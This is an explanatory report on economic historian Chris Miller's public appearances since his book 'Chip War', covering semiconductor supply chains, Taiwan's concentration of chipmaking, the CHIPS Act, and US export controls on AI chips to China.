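# Chris Miller's interviews, podcasts and talks on chips and AI geopolitics

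## Who is Chris Miller, and where has he spoken since "Chip War"?

Chris Miller is an American economic historian at Tufts University's Fletcher School. His book *Chip War: The Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology* came out in October 2022, became a New York Times bestseller and won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year Award. In the four years since, he has explained semiconductors and the rivalry between the United States and China over them to podcast audiences, business conferences, universities and congressional panels. He came to the subject as an outsider, telling the head of Arm, which licenses processor designs, in *Tech Unheard Episode 3* (January 2025) that he had "no background in semiconductors or anything related to them".

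### From Soviet history to chips

Miller studied history at Harvard and Yale, lectured at the New Economic School in Moscow and has written three books on Russia, according to his biography for *The Promise and Peril of Computer Chips with Tufts Professor Chris Miller*, a podcast from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. A puzzle about the Soviet Union led him to semiconductors. The country made its own atomic weapons and put the first satellite and the first person into space, he said in EconoFact's *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?* (2022), but it never mastered computing power, so it fell behind economically and militarily. Soviet engineers knew about the technology and were trying to build their own integrated circuits within a couple of years of the American invention, he told Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas. A key reason for the failure, he concluded in *The War Over the World's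 Most Critical Technology*, a written interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, was that Russia could never manufacture cutting-edge chips.

Miller returns to the gap between understanding a technology and producing it reliably in volume when he talks about China. In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, the economics writer Noah Smith asked him how hard it would be to copy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Miller thought the unique parts would be hard to reproduce, but he emphasized reliability more. Each machine has hundreds of thousands of components, and if each broke down once a year, the machine would almost never work.

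*Chip War* traces the chip industry from its beginnings in American defence spending, when the first big orders were for the guidance computers of the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile. It argues that computing power has underpinned military and economic strength ever since. Making advanced chips now depends on a few companies in a few countries, which gives those countries leverage over everyone else and leaves the world economy exposed to a crisis over Taiwan.

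### How companies design and make chips

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying many transistors, tiny switches whose on and off states represent the ones and zeros of digital computing. Miller told EconoFact that an advanced phone chip could hold a billion or more transistors, each a couple of dozen nanometres (billionths of a metre) across or smaller. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the most economical number of transistors per chip was doubling every year. The pace later slowed to about every two years, but Miller says the cost of processing or storing a piece of data has fallen roughly a billionfold since 1960.

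In the chip industry's early days, a company such as Texas Instruments made its own wafers, chemicals and test equipment. Miller thinks it was largely inevitable that this work would later be split among firms, because no single firm could keep up with every speciality as each became more complex. The most important division is between design and manufacture. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes only chips that other firms design. Miller told the Council on Foreign Relations that it produces 90% of the world's most advanced processors. He gave EconoFact the example of a phone chip. Engineers in the United States, Britain and Israel design it, TSMC fabricates it with American, Japanese and Dutch machines and often Japanese chemicals, and a plant in a country such as Malaysia may package it. He prefers to call this chain "international" instead of "global", because only a few countries control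 access to it. A chokepoint is a step that so few can perform that they can deny it to others.

The best-known chokepoint is lithography, the printing of patterns onto silicon. The manufacturer coats the silicon with chemicals that react to patterned light, which lets it etch the shapes that become transistors. Finer shapes need light of a shorter wavelength. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines. To produce the light, a machine fires droplets of tin 30 millionths of a metre wide through a vacuum at 200 miles an hour and hits each one twice with a laser, 50,000 times a second. Miller said in 2022 that the technology had taken three or four decades to develop and that each machine cost $150 million. Machines of all kinds account for about 70% of the cost of a cutting-edge factory, he told Noahpinion, so a government that controls their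 sale has leverage over the whole factory.

AI relies on the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first made for drawing images, because it does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of the leading GPUs, and Miller credits much of its position to CUDA, the programming interface that developers already know. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is packaged next to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron were making HBM when Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, joined Miller for ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in August 2025.

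Heim's example there was Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to fit American rules for sales to China. It calculates about seven times more slowly than the H100 but moves data to and from memory faster, at about four terabytes a second. This makes it poor for training a large AI system but good for running a finished one, where memory matters more. Anyone who ranks chips by a single number will miss this difference, and much of the later argument over what to sell China depends on it.

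### The rules of 7 October 2022

Within days of the book's publication, the US Commerce Department issued export controls on both the chips China could buy and the tools it could use to make its own. Companies now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to sell China a chip that both reached a set calculation speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data rate mattered because training a large AI system takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's best AI chips at the time, the A100 and H100, met both conditions. The department also claimed authority over such chips when foreign factories made them with American software or tools, so Chinese designers could not order equivalents from TSMC.

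For tools, the department required a licence to equip Chinese factories that made any of the following:

- processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (the figure is an industry label, and smaller means more advanced)
- working memory of 18 nanometres or less
- storage memory with 128 or more layers of cells

American citizens and permanent residents also needed a licence to help such a factory. The chip limits immediately restricted what China could buy, while the tool limits were meant to restrict what it could make years later. In *Back to the Future*, the research firm Rhodium Group called the change a "paradigm shift" in export controls.

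Miller described the means of enforcing these rules in the EconoFact interview, which appeared five days before them, though he did not forecast the rules themselves. He said that most of the chips China imported fell under American export restrictions because their makers used American design software or machine tools. He and the host also discussed Yangtze Memory Technologies, a state-backed Chinese firm that mainly makes storage memory, the business that the 128-layer limit then directly affected.

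This was good timing for Miller, and Smith wrote that he had been "in high demand" ever since. There was also a shortage of people who could explain the industry to outsiders. Miller told Haas that before the last five years, chip companies and the American government had gone 10 or 15 years with much less contact, so a whole generation of officials had never engaged with the industry. Many journalists outside the technology press also had to learn about it quickly. Haas said he told people in Washington who wanted a primer to read Miller's book.

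The demand lasted because the rules kept changing. Washington tightened them in 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025, but by August it was letting Nvidia sell the chip again in return for a 15% payment to the government. That deal prompted the ChinaTalk episode.

### The appearances and what survives of them

The early interviews mostly cover the basics. *Microchips Are the New Oil With Chris Miller* (2023), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, took up the same comparison as EconoFact. Miller then reached a general audience through Ezra Klein's podcast in April 2023. WWSG, a speakers' bureau, has the transcript on its website under the title *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World*.

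Miller later spoke at more specialised events. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies event *Emerging Policy Issues for Foundational Semiconductors* (2024), he and an executive of the German chipmaker Infineon discussed the chips that power most of the digital economy. Later that year he gave the lecture *Chip War 2.0* (2024) at the World Knowledge Forum, a South Korean business conference.

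By the end of 2025, Miller had submitted a written statement, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), to a Senate subcommittee. In April 2026 he appeared at *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. Between the statement and the hearing, he gave a university lecture, which Regan's *Chips and Chokepoints* (2026) summarises, and a short broadcast interview, Bloomberg's *Chris Miller Talks AI Demand, Chips* (2026). His most recent major appearance was with Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, both senior national security officials under President Biden. They recorded The Long Game Podcast's *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* on 1 December 2026, two days before Nvidia's chief executive testified in public about chips reaching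 China.

| Date | Venue | Type | Main subject | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2022 | EconoFact | Podcast | What chips are and who makes them | Full transcript |
| 23 January 2023 | ITIF | Podcast | Chips as the "new oil" | Automatic transcript |
| 4 April 2023 | The Ezra Klein Show | Podcast | Chips and the modern world | Transcript from WWSG |
| 5 February 2024 | CSIS | Online panel | Foundational chips | Webcast |
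| 2024 | World Knowledge Forum | Lecture by Miller | Chips in economics and world politics | Third-party transcript |
| 23 January 2025 | Arm | Company podcast | History and future of the industry | Full transcript |
| 13 August 2025 | ChinaTalk | Podcast | Sales of the H20 to China | Transcript |
| 2 December 2025 | Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia | Testimony by Miller | Competition with China in AI | Written statement |
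| 26 February 2026 | Carnegie Mellon University | Lecture | Geopolitics of AI supply chains | Summary by Regan |
| 26 February 2026 | Bloomberg | Broadcast interview | AI demand and the chip industry | 11 minutes of audio |
| 30 April 2026 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Testimony | How China acquires data | Official transcript |
| 3 December 2026 | The Long Game Podcast | Podcast | Nvidia, China and export controls | Audio, with two quotations in a producer's note |

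Less written material is available for 2026 than for earlier years. Carnegie Mellon published a summary with a few quotations, and Bloomberg and The Long Game published recordings. The main exception is the Commission's transcript of a hearing on data that only partly concerned chips.

Transcripts also need some care. In EconoFact's, the EUV machine shoots "a ball of 10", where the host meant tin. In the same conversation, Miller first said that making a chip takes several thousand steps and later said 2,000. His spoken figures are best treated as approximate. His written interviews with Noahpinion and the Council on Foreign Relations and his written Senate statement are better guides to his exact position.

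### Affiliations and interests

Miller is a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, and he also does commercial work. According to a biography Arm published in 2025, he advises businesses and asset managers at the consultancy Greenmantle, sits on a geopolitics advisory council at McKinsey, and advises semiconductor and other technology startups and investors. The quantum-computing company PsiQuantum has a similar biography on its website, titled *Dr. Chris Miller*, which lists no position for him at the firm. Neither company names the startups or investors. The biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published for his April 2026 testimony lists only the Fletcher School and AEI.

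None of this is unusual for a policy expert, and there is no sign that a client has shaped what he says. But some of his recommendations could benefit the kind of companies he advises. He told Noahpinion, for instance, that research money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, should help startups, including by giving them access to expensive tools. There is a decent public case for that, but an adviser to chip startups would also be expected to favour it. Without knowing who his clients are, listeners can't tell how often his recommendations also serve his clients' interests.

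Many of his hosts have a stake too. Haas asked him about the rules of the industry in which Arm makes its money. The investment firm Sixth Street interviewed him for *Chris Miller, Author of Chip War*, and McKinsey published *Author Chris Miller on the global influence of semiconductors*. The venture-capital firm a16z rebroadcast the ChinaTalk episode as *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (2025). EconoFact belongs to the Fletcher School, so its host was interviewing a colleague, and AEI interviewed its own fellow in *Chris Miller* (2024).

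Sullivan has a political stake in how export controls are judged. He was national security adviser when the Biden administration issued the October 2022 controls, so when Miller argued on Sullivan's podcast that export controls had seriously limited China's AI development, he was judging his host's policy favourably.

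## Why does he say dependence on foreign chips and equipment is dangerous?

Miller's argument starts with where chips are made. When he spoke to EconoFact in October 2022, Taiwan made 90% of the world's most advanced processors and the Korean peninsula made 44% of its memory chips. A war could cut off either place, and he thought even a disruption to trade would do great damage, because almost every industry depends on chips. He was worried about the manufacturing step, above all in Taiwan, rather than the whole supply chain, since many steps happen in several countries.

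He took the chip shortage of the previous two years as a warning. Factories made more chips in 2020 than in 2019, and output grew by at least 10% in 2021, but demand grew faster. In the summer of 2022 General Motors had almost 100,000 vehicles in a lot waiting for parts. If a shortage could happen while supply was rising, a fall in supply would be much worse.

Miller said that even a relatively small chance of a war over Taiwan had a large expected cost because the loss would be so large, and that this was why Washington wanted more factories at home. He put no number on the chance or the loss, but made-up figures show how the argument works. A 1% chance each year of a $5 trillion loss is an expected cost of $50 billion a year, more than the $39 billion the CHIPS Act set aside in total for factories. But the subsidies are only worth the part of the loss they prevent. If the new factories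 would prevent a tenth of it, they would save $5 billion a year and take about eight years to pay for themselves. So the case for building at home depends heavily on how much of Taiwan's output American factories could replace.

Miller said little about AI in this early version. He mentioned more autonomous military systems, but otherwise talked about phones, cars and missiles. In spring 2023 he told Ezra Klein, in the interview that WWSG transcribed, that Nvidia made all its leading chips at TSMC. AI developers in America, Europe and China therefore all depended on the same Taiwanese company.

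### Why chips are more concentrated than oil

The comparison with oil comes from the economist Larry Summers, who wrote that semiconductors may be to this century what oil was to the last. EconoFact's host raised it with Miller, who accepts that the two matter on a similar scale and agrees that China spends more on importing chips than oil. But he thinks chips are much easier to cut off, because a country refused oil by one producer can usually buy it from another.

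In WWSG's transcript, Miller first explains that smaller transistors need more expensive tools and more specialised knowledge, so few companies can afford to keep up. A company that makes more chips can spread those costs over more customers and use data from each chip to improve its process, so the leader becomes both cheaper and better. By 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were near the front in processors, and Miller expected no fourth company to join them for at least five years.

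The same pressures have left only a few suppliers, sometimes just one, of the most advanced design software, chemicals and machine tools. A chipmaker needs all of these, so losing any one of them can stop production. A newcomer can't quickly replace a lost supplier, since the laser alone in an EUV machine has 457,329 parts.

Dependence on foreign suppliers gives power to whoever controls a chokepoint, which political scientists call "weaponized interdependence". Miller's example was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that the first Trump administration put out of business by denying it American tools. The United States is vulnerable in the same way wherever someone else controls a step in production. In his February 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon, which Regan summarised, Miller said that no country could make even a moderately advanced chip alone. He accepted that America would always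 import a great deal, and suggested judging each import by its "supply elasticity". Foreign supply is less of a worry if a product has many sources or if producers can easily make more of it, but neither is true of advanced chips.

The oil comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. An economy burns its oil and needs more the next day, but losing Taiwan's chips would only stop companies from making new devices, and existing devices would keep working.

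### What would happen if TSMC stopped

Ezra Klein asked Miller to imagine a computer virus that permanently disabled every TSMC site. According to WWSG's transcript, Miller expected a global economic crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. Companies would struggle to build a mobile phone anywhere for a year or so. PC production would fall by a third, perhaps by half, and the construction of data centres and phone masts would more or less stop. Makers of dishwashers and cars would suffer too, since Taiwan produces many simpler chips. A new car has about a thousand chips, and Miller guessed that 10% to 30% of them came from Taiwan.

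The comparison to the Great Depression is Miller's judgement, and he cited no economic model for it. His most solid number came from the recent shortage, which cost carmakers an estimated $200 billion in sales. Klein's scenario is harsher than many real crises would be, because a blockade could end with the factories intact. Still, carmakers lost those sales while total world chip output was rising, so a long stoppage in Taiwan seems almost certain to be very expensive.

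Some people in Taiwan see this as protection. The government there calls it a "silicon shield", meaning that an attack would harm everyone, including China, too much for anyone to try it. Miller told Klein this might be true, but he wasn't sure. He told EconoFact that China would certainly damage its own economy by attacking, but that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had just shown that autocrats don't always put the economy first. He thought Xi Jinping had come to care less about growth and more about national pride and geopolitical influence. Beijing and Washington had also been involved in the dispute over Taiwan since 1949, before chips existed. China has not attacked since those interviews, but fear of losing a war would explain that just as well as the chips do.

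Miller accepts that Taiwan's chips give the United States a reason to keep the peace. Each new factory in Arizona reduces the harm a war would do, but it also weakens the American interest in preventing one. He did not discuss this tradeoff with either host. It matters little while Arizona's share of production is small, but it would matter more if the reshoring programme succeeded.

### Chips and military power

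In the Noahpinion interview, Noah Smith raised the common objection that weapons mostly use older chips, which China can already make. Miller agreed that the weapons themselves mostly do. He compared them to cars, in which most chips do simple jobs such as moving a window, but the most valuable features need better chips, including some in distant data centres. The Himars rockets that Ukraine fires at Russian forces don't need very advanced chips. Finding a target before it moves is harder, and telling a tank from a truck takes satellites, other sensors and a lot of computing power. A missile that has to dodge defences while the enemy jams GPS also needs better chips of its own.

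Miller said engineers can design around the lack of any single chip, but they lose some performance, reliability or energy efficiency each time. His example was Russia, which used smuggled Western chips that weren't designed for its weapons and couldn't be sure they were genuine. American forces have better access, but TSMC makes most of the advanced processors in data centres, so a war over Taiwan would interrupt the supply of new chips just when they were most needed.

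### The CHIPS Act and the cost of building in America

In WWSG's transcript, Miller said the CHIPS Act provided about $10 billion for research in addition to the $39 billion for factories. The factory money was meant to offset U.S. building costs, which were roughly 20% higher than in Taiwan or South Korea. He had no doubt about the immediate effect: "If you pay companies to build factories, they're going to build them." But he doubted that Congress would fund a second round, so costs would have to fall for companies to keep investing.

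Klein, who had read the government's funding notice, objected that the programme offered subsidies and added conditions, such as child care for workers, but did very little to make a factory cheaper to build or run. Miller replied that many of the conditions were preferences and that the Commerce Department seemed willing to be flexible, but he agreed that the programme could lose focus and that much of the work on costs remained.

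His own remedies, which he set out for Noahpinion, were more practical:

- Congress should make permanent the Act's tax credit for investment in chip factories. Machines are most of a factory's cost and have the same price everywhere, so tax treatment can decide where a company builds.
- Agencies should have strict time limits for approving or rejecting permits, which took longer in the United States than in Europe.
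- American regulators should accept Taiwanese and South Korean safety and construction rules, so that companies could copy factories that already work.
- More research money should go to prototypes, which are expensive enough to keep startups out of the industry.

He also wanted more visas for chip workers.

### Arizona and Intel since 2023

Companies did build factories in the United States. TSMC's first Arizona factory is making 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits, according to the Digitimes report *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its existing American commitment of $165 billion, for a total of 12 factories and a research centre. President Trump helped break ground on the expansion in early December, which the White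 House celebrated in *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced "another $100 billion" there, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Arizona Expansion* (Levytam, 2026), though he may have been referring to the July pledge.

It is less clear that the cost problem has gone away. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) describes demand for AI chips strong enough to make TSMC expand its 3-nanometre production beyond its usual limits. A company in that position can tolerate expensive factories. Analysts cited in another TrendForce report expected TSMC to raise prices by 3–5% in 2026, but possibly by more than 10% at its American plants. Miller's harder question, whether companies will keep investing without subsidies, is still open.

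Arizona is also further behind Taiwan than he expected. In 2023 he repeated TSMC's statement that it would be one generation behind. It is now two behind, since TSMC is expanding 2-nanometre production in Taiwan while Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips and won't produce 3-nanometre ones in volume until the second half of 2027. Miller also said that Arizona would not make iPhone processors. That prediction may have been wrong, because the plant now supplies Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026), and a 4-nanometre chip could run an older iPhone. TrendForce reported that TSMC had sent the first Arizona chips to Taiwan for advanced packaging. If the chips still have to go there before anyone can use them, the American factory does not help much in a crisis.

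The strongest objection to reshoring is that it can't replace Taiwan. Trump has claimed that America could take 50% of the world chip market. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that American capacity would not match that of Taiwan, where TSMC plans 16 factories, ANI reported in *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026). TSMC's plans support this. *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that TSMC's Wei expected the completed Arizona site to have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and better, which would leave most of it in Taiwan. He said this before the Arizona plan grew to 12 factories. The objection is a good answer to Trump, but it is weaker against Miller, who argued for reducing the damage from a crisis and never said America could make everything itself. A 30% share would reduce that damage a lot, though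 not for years.

Intel was the other hope. Miller told Smith in 2023 that it planned to catch up with TSMC's technology by 2025 and had hit every technical target so far. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity at around 90,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of the year, with some estimates as high as 140,000. It puts the limit of Intel's competing 18A line at about 40,000. These figures are rough and compare only capacity, so they don't show whether Intel's technology had caught up by 2025. But Miller says the company that makes more chips learns faster, and Intel is still behind in volume.

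Miller was right about the tax credit's deadline. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) called the credit a subsidy for data centres and urged Congress to let it expire as scheduled at the end of 2026. The industry association SEMI has lobbied for an extension (Read, *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*). Miller wanted the credit made permanent, but Congress had not done so as of mid-November.

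### From access to trust

By 2026 Miller was also worried about foreign technology that Americans could easily get. He ended the Carnegie Mellon lecture by saying, in Regan's paraphrase, that the main concern about chips is access today but will be trust tomorrow. Devices increasingly process information and communicate on their own, so it matters who writes their software and who can change it later.

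He applied this to cars in his written *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (April 2026). Modern cars have microphones and cameras that monitor the driver, and cameras and laser sensors that map the street. A foreign intelligence service with access to them could listen to an official's phone calls or watch who drives into a military base. Manufacturers also update cars remotely, so a malicious update could disable them or start a fire by tampering with the battery management software.

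Miller's best evidence came from Norway. A team led by the researcher Tor Indstøy bought a car made by the Chinese company NIO and found that about 90% of its data went to China. The car kept transmitting even when it seemed to be off. Oslo's transport authority drove a Chinese-made bus deep into a mine to cut its connections, and concluded that the battery's manufacturer could use software updates as a kill switch. Danish officials who looked into the same risk knew of no case in which anyone had actually shut down a bus. Miller thought China could threaten this kind of sabotage during a Taiwan crisis to put pressure on other countries, especially in Europe.

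Miller's main remedy was the ICTS (information and communications technology and services) authority, which lets the Commerce Department restrict technology from hostile countries. The department had already used it to limit Chinese software and connectivity equipment in cars. But the authority is based on an executive order, and he wrote that the office in charge had been inactive under the current Trump administration. He therefore wanted Congress to put the authority into law. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese equipment in data centres was a natural next target. He said tariffs would not help because they apply to whole cars, and an American or Japanese car can contain a risky Chinese part.

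The Commission's vice chair, Michael Kuiken, asked why Americans shouldn't just give up, since Google and Amazon have their data anyway and even tyre-pressure sensors reveal where a car is. Miller answered that it matters who holds the data and how much they have. He said he could judge Google by its record, whereas the Chinese Communist Party can demand data from a Chinese company. He added that a car's location is far more useful when combined with data from a microphone and ten cameras. Kuiken replied that he could buy a lot of this information. That weakens the argument about spying, since China can buy it too, but it doesn't affect the argument about sabotage, because a data broker can't sell anyone the ability to stop a car.

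In July a Senate committee passed a bill to ban connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Joint Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026). The Alliance for American Manufacturing said the bill would write the existing Commerce Department rule into law and strengthen it. This gives Miller much of what he asked for, but he had advised targeting specific components rather than relying on broad bans. A ban on whole cars also costs buyers money. The Next Web's *Chinese parts already power American cars* reports that the average new car in America lists for more than $49,000, while Chinese buyers can choose from over 200 electric models under $25,000. Miller agreed at the hearing that America needed a better alternative at a competitive price.

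### China's own chokepoints

China can cut off supplies too. In 2025 it announced export controls on rare earth magnets and restricted exports of simple chips that the company Nexperia made in China, and both moves disrupted car production. Miller blamed the carmakers for being unprepared. They had heard repeated warnings about simple chips, and Beijing had spent years tightening its controls on minerals. He concluded that the industry could not manage this risk alone. The Nexperia case broadens his 2022 argument, which was mainly about advanced processors and a possible war, because China withheld some of the simplest chips in a car during peacetime.

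In *The chip war's next battleground* (The Straits Times, 22 November 2026), Miller wrote that AI supply chains now looked likely to be the main battleground between the American and Chinese governments. He pointed out that chipmaking tools contain rare earths, so China has some leverage over the machines that America and its allies refuse to sell it. A summit in Shenzhen that week had ended without extending the trade truce, which had steadied relations since October 2025 and runs out in January 2027.

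## Does he think export controls on China work, and has the record borne him out?

Miller thinks the controls work, but he is more confident about those on chipmaking machines than those on AI chips. He argues that the machine controls have badly slowed China's chip industry, but he has found much less evidence that the chip controls have held back China's AI models.

### Why Washington acted

Ezra Klein asked Miller in spring 2023 what had changed between the first Trump administration and Biden's. In WWSG's transcript, Miller answered that Trump officials had mainly worried about stolen technology and Chinese equipment in phone networks. Biden officials shared those worries but were also thinking about AI. They had realised that training the best systems would take more data every year, and therefore more advanced chips, which American companies designed. They couldn't predict how other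 countries would use AI, but they felt certain it would have large military and intelligence uses. This reasoning led to the October 2022 rules.

Noah Smith had expected Washington to keep such controls in reserve to deter an attack on Taiwan. Miller told Noahpinion that threatened sanctions had just failed to deter Russia from invading Ukraine. Waiting would also have let some Chinese firms keep catching up with the help of imported tools.

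### What he predicted in 2023

Miller made several statements that year that can now be checked:

- The limits on AI chips would start to matter only after a couple of years, because China had imported a large stock before the ban. After that, training AI would become harder in China than in America, Europe or Japan.
- The chance of China buying EUV machines through third countries was "close to zero".
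- American policy was in a "sweet spot". The controls probably slowed China, but Chinese firms still spent billions of dollars a year on American chips and so helped to fund American chip companies.
- Washington would have to keep updating the rules as China set up shell companies, but should be cautious about major expansions for the time being.

The EUV prediction seems to have held. ASML makes only dozens of advanced machines a year for a handful of customers, moving one takes several aircraft, and ASML staff stay on site to keep it running. Two years later, Miller still described Chinese chipmakers as having to use second-best equipment.

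Washington soon went further than he had advised. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that new rules that October stopped Nvidia from selling two more AI chips to China. Miller had expected updates of that kind, but ITIF (2025) also lists limits on high-bandwidth memory, on less advanced chips and on sales to more countries. The memory limits look useful in hindsight. Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk in August 2025 that China was struggling to get this memory, which Huawei needs for its AI chips. Miller's advice to hold back was probably too cautious on memory.

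### Do controls push China to make its own chips?

Smith thought the most important argument against the controls was that China would have kept buying American chips if Washington had let it. According to that argument, China would learn to make everything itself once it was cut off, and American companies would lose the market for good.

Miller replied that this got the order backward. China's leaders had talked about ending their dependence since at least 2014 and had spent billions of dollars a year on it. FDD (2025), published by a Washington think tank that supports the controls, gives the same history. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year.

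Miller is right about the dates, but they don't fully answer the objection. A government can want self-sufficiency for years while its companies keep buying better foreign products. Miller himself acknowledged in 2023 that the controls might have changed the relationship between Chinese firms and the state, but said he hadn't seen anyone explain how.

Heim said on ChinaTalk that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would rather use Nvidia's chips, but also buy Huawei's because Washington could cut off their supply of Nvidia chips at any time. Mueller concludes in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers.

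How much this matters depends on whether Chinese factories can meet the new demand. Limits on AI chips give Huawei more customers, but limits on chipmaking machines stop it from making enough chips to supply them. The self-sufficiency objection is therefore good against controlling AI chips alone, but weaker against controlling both. Heim added that most advanced chips go into other products, especially phones, so Chinese chipmaking would improve even if nobody bought Huawei's AI chips.

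### His July 2025 assessment

Miller gives his fullest written judgement in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which covers China's chipmaking, its AI models and its share of the world market for AI infrastructure.

Miller found that export controls had their largest effect on chipmaking. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received an EUV machine in 2019 if Washington had not pressed the Dutch government to block the sale. Miller thinks SMIC would then have bought many more with the government's help and become second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024.

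He repeated the argument to Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer in December 2026. According to The Long Game Podcast's producer, he said it was "hard to disagree" that China would now be the second-largest maker of leading-edge chips, far ahead of South Korea and the United States. That claim is open to some doubt, because Samsung and Intel could buy EUV machines too, yet Miller told Klein in 2023 that Samsung made only a tenth of the most advanced processors and that Intel was a generation or two behind. SMIC would have had a lot of state money, but EUV machines alone would not have guaranteed it second place.

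The Dutch decision came three years before the October 2022 rules. So if Miller is right about SMIC, much of the credit belongs to the first Trump administration rather than the Biden administration, in which Sullivan served.

The limits on AI chips had achieved less. When asked whether they had held back Chinese models, Miller said "not really", because benchmarks showed American and Chinese models fairly evenly matched. His 2023 prediction was about how hard training would be, and it has some support, since the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that chip bans were a bigger problem than money. But by mid-2025 the extra difficulty had not made Chinese models clearly worse.

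Miller thought the chip shortage might show up when companies tried to serve many users. DeepSeek had restricted access to its service, presumably because it lacked chips. Yet according to media reports, up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, which would be surprising if the shortage were severe. Miller suggested that the controls might have led state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons, but admitted that the evidence was weak.

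Miller found only one announced deal to export Huawei's AI chips, for 3,000 of them in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. Nvidia's better chips and software would have kept Huawei's market share low anyway. But Huawei also couldn't make enough chips for China, let alone for export, and Miller reasonably credits this partly to the controls.

### The case for selling

Nvidia and its supporters in the Trump administration also want America to lead in AI, and they think selling chips to China would help. They argue that each chip Nvidia sells there replaces a Huawei sale, so Huawei loses revenue and the developers who would have improved its software. The sales would also fund Nvidia's research. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, estimated that they could reach $10 billion to $15 billion a year. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wanted to keep Chinese customers "addicted"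 to American chips. Washington could later threaten to cut off customers who depended on the chips, but it loses that leverage if it bans sales now.

The risk may also be small. Heim conceded that an H20 will hardly matter in five or six years because chips improve so fast. If AI does not prove decisive in that time, selling old chips would do America little harm. A Brookings article makes roughly this case for looser controls. ITIF agrees that the Chinese military should not get advanced AI technology, but calls cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Others add that selling these chips would strengthen Taiwan's "silicon shield".

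Miller's "sweet spot" supports part of this case, since he too wanted China to keep paying for American chips. On ChinaTalk he mostly questioned whether the dependence would last. Copying an EUV machine might take a decade, so a factory that relies on one has no quick replacement. Heim thought AI chips were different, because Google and OpenAI had already shown that a company can switch to another kind at a one-time cost. Miller also pointed out that most of the advanced chips China buys from Taiwan are for phones and PCs, so selling it AI chips would change little.

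Heim thought the number of chips mattered more than the quality of each one. Nvidia might sell China a million H20s, five times Lutnick's figure for Huawei's annual output. That would add far more computing power than China could produce itself, whatever the effect on Huawei's sales.

Miller also asked which companies gain from each kind of control. Limits on chipmaking machines hurt ASML but protect TSMC from Chinese competition, while limits on AI chips hurt Nvidia but protect American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. After Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 for a 25% fee, Miller (2025) argued in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* that cloud services often earn margins above 25%, so America could lose more in cloud business than it gained in fees.

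Microsoft and Amazon backed the Gain AI Act, a proposal that would have given Congress 30 days' notice of high-end chip sales to China and the right to block them. The White House lobbied successfully against it. Miller took the companies' support as a sign that the industry was starting to favor export controls. Their support is good evidence of their commercial interests, but they would want to keep chips from Chinese competitors whether or not doing so made America safer.

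### What China actually bought

Beijing then did much of the restricting itself. According to another Brookings article, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20 after Washington allowed sales again, and Nvidia stopped making it without having sold any. Schneider had said on ChinaTalk that demand would continue. Miller had been more careful, and thought Chinese officials who criticised the chip might really fear spying, want firms to buy from Huawei, or be pressing Nvidia to lobby Washington for more.

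He had also raised this possibility in 2023, when he wondered whether Beijing would push companies to buy Chinese chips "even if they're worse". It was a perceptive question. Such a policy weakens the plan to keep China addicted to American chips, because customers can't become dependent on chips their government won't let them buy. It also undermines his "sweet spot", which assumed that Beijing would keep letting firms spend billions on American chips.

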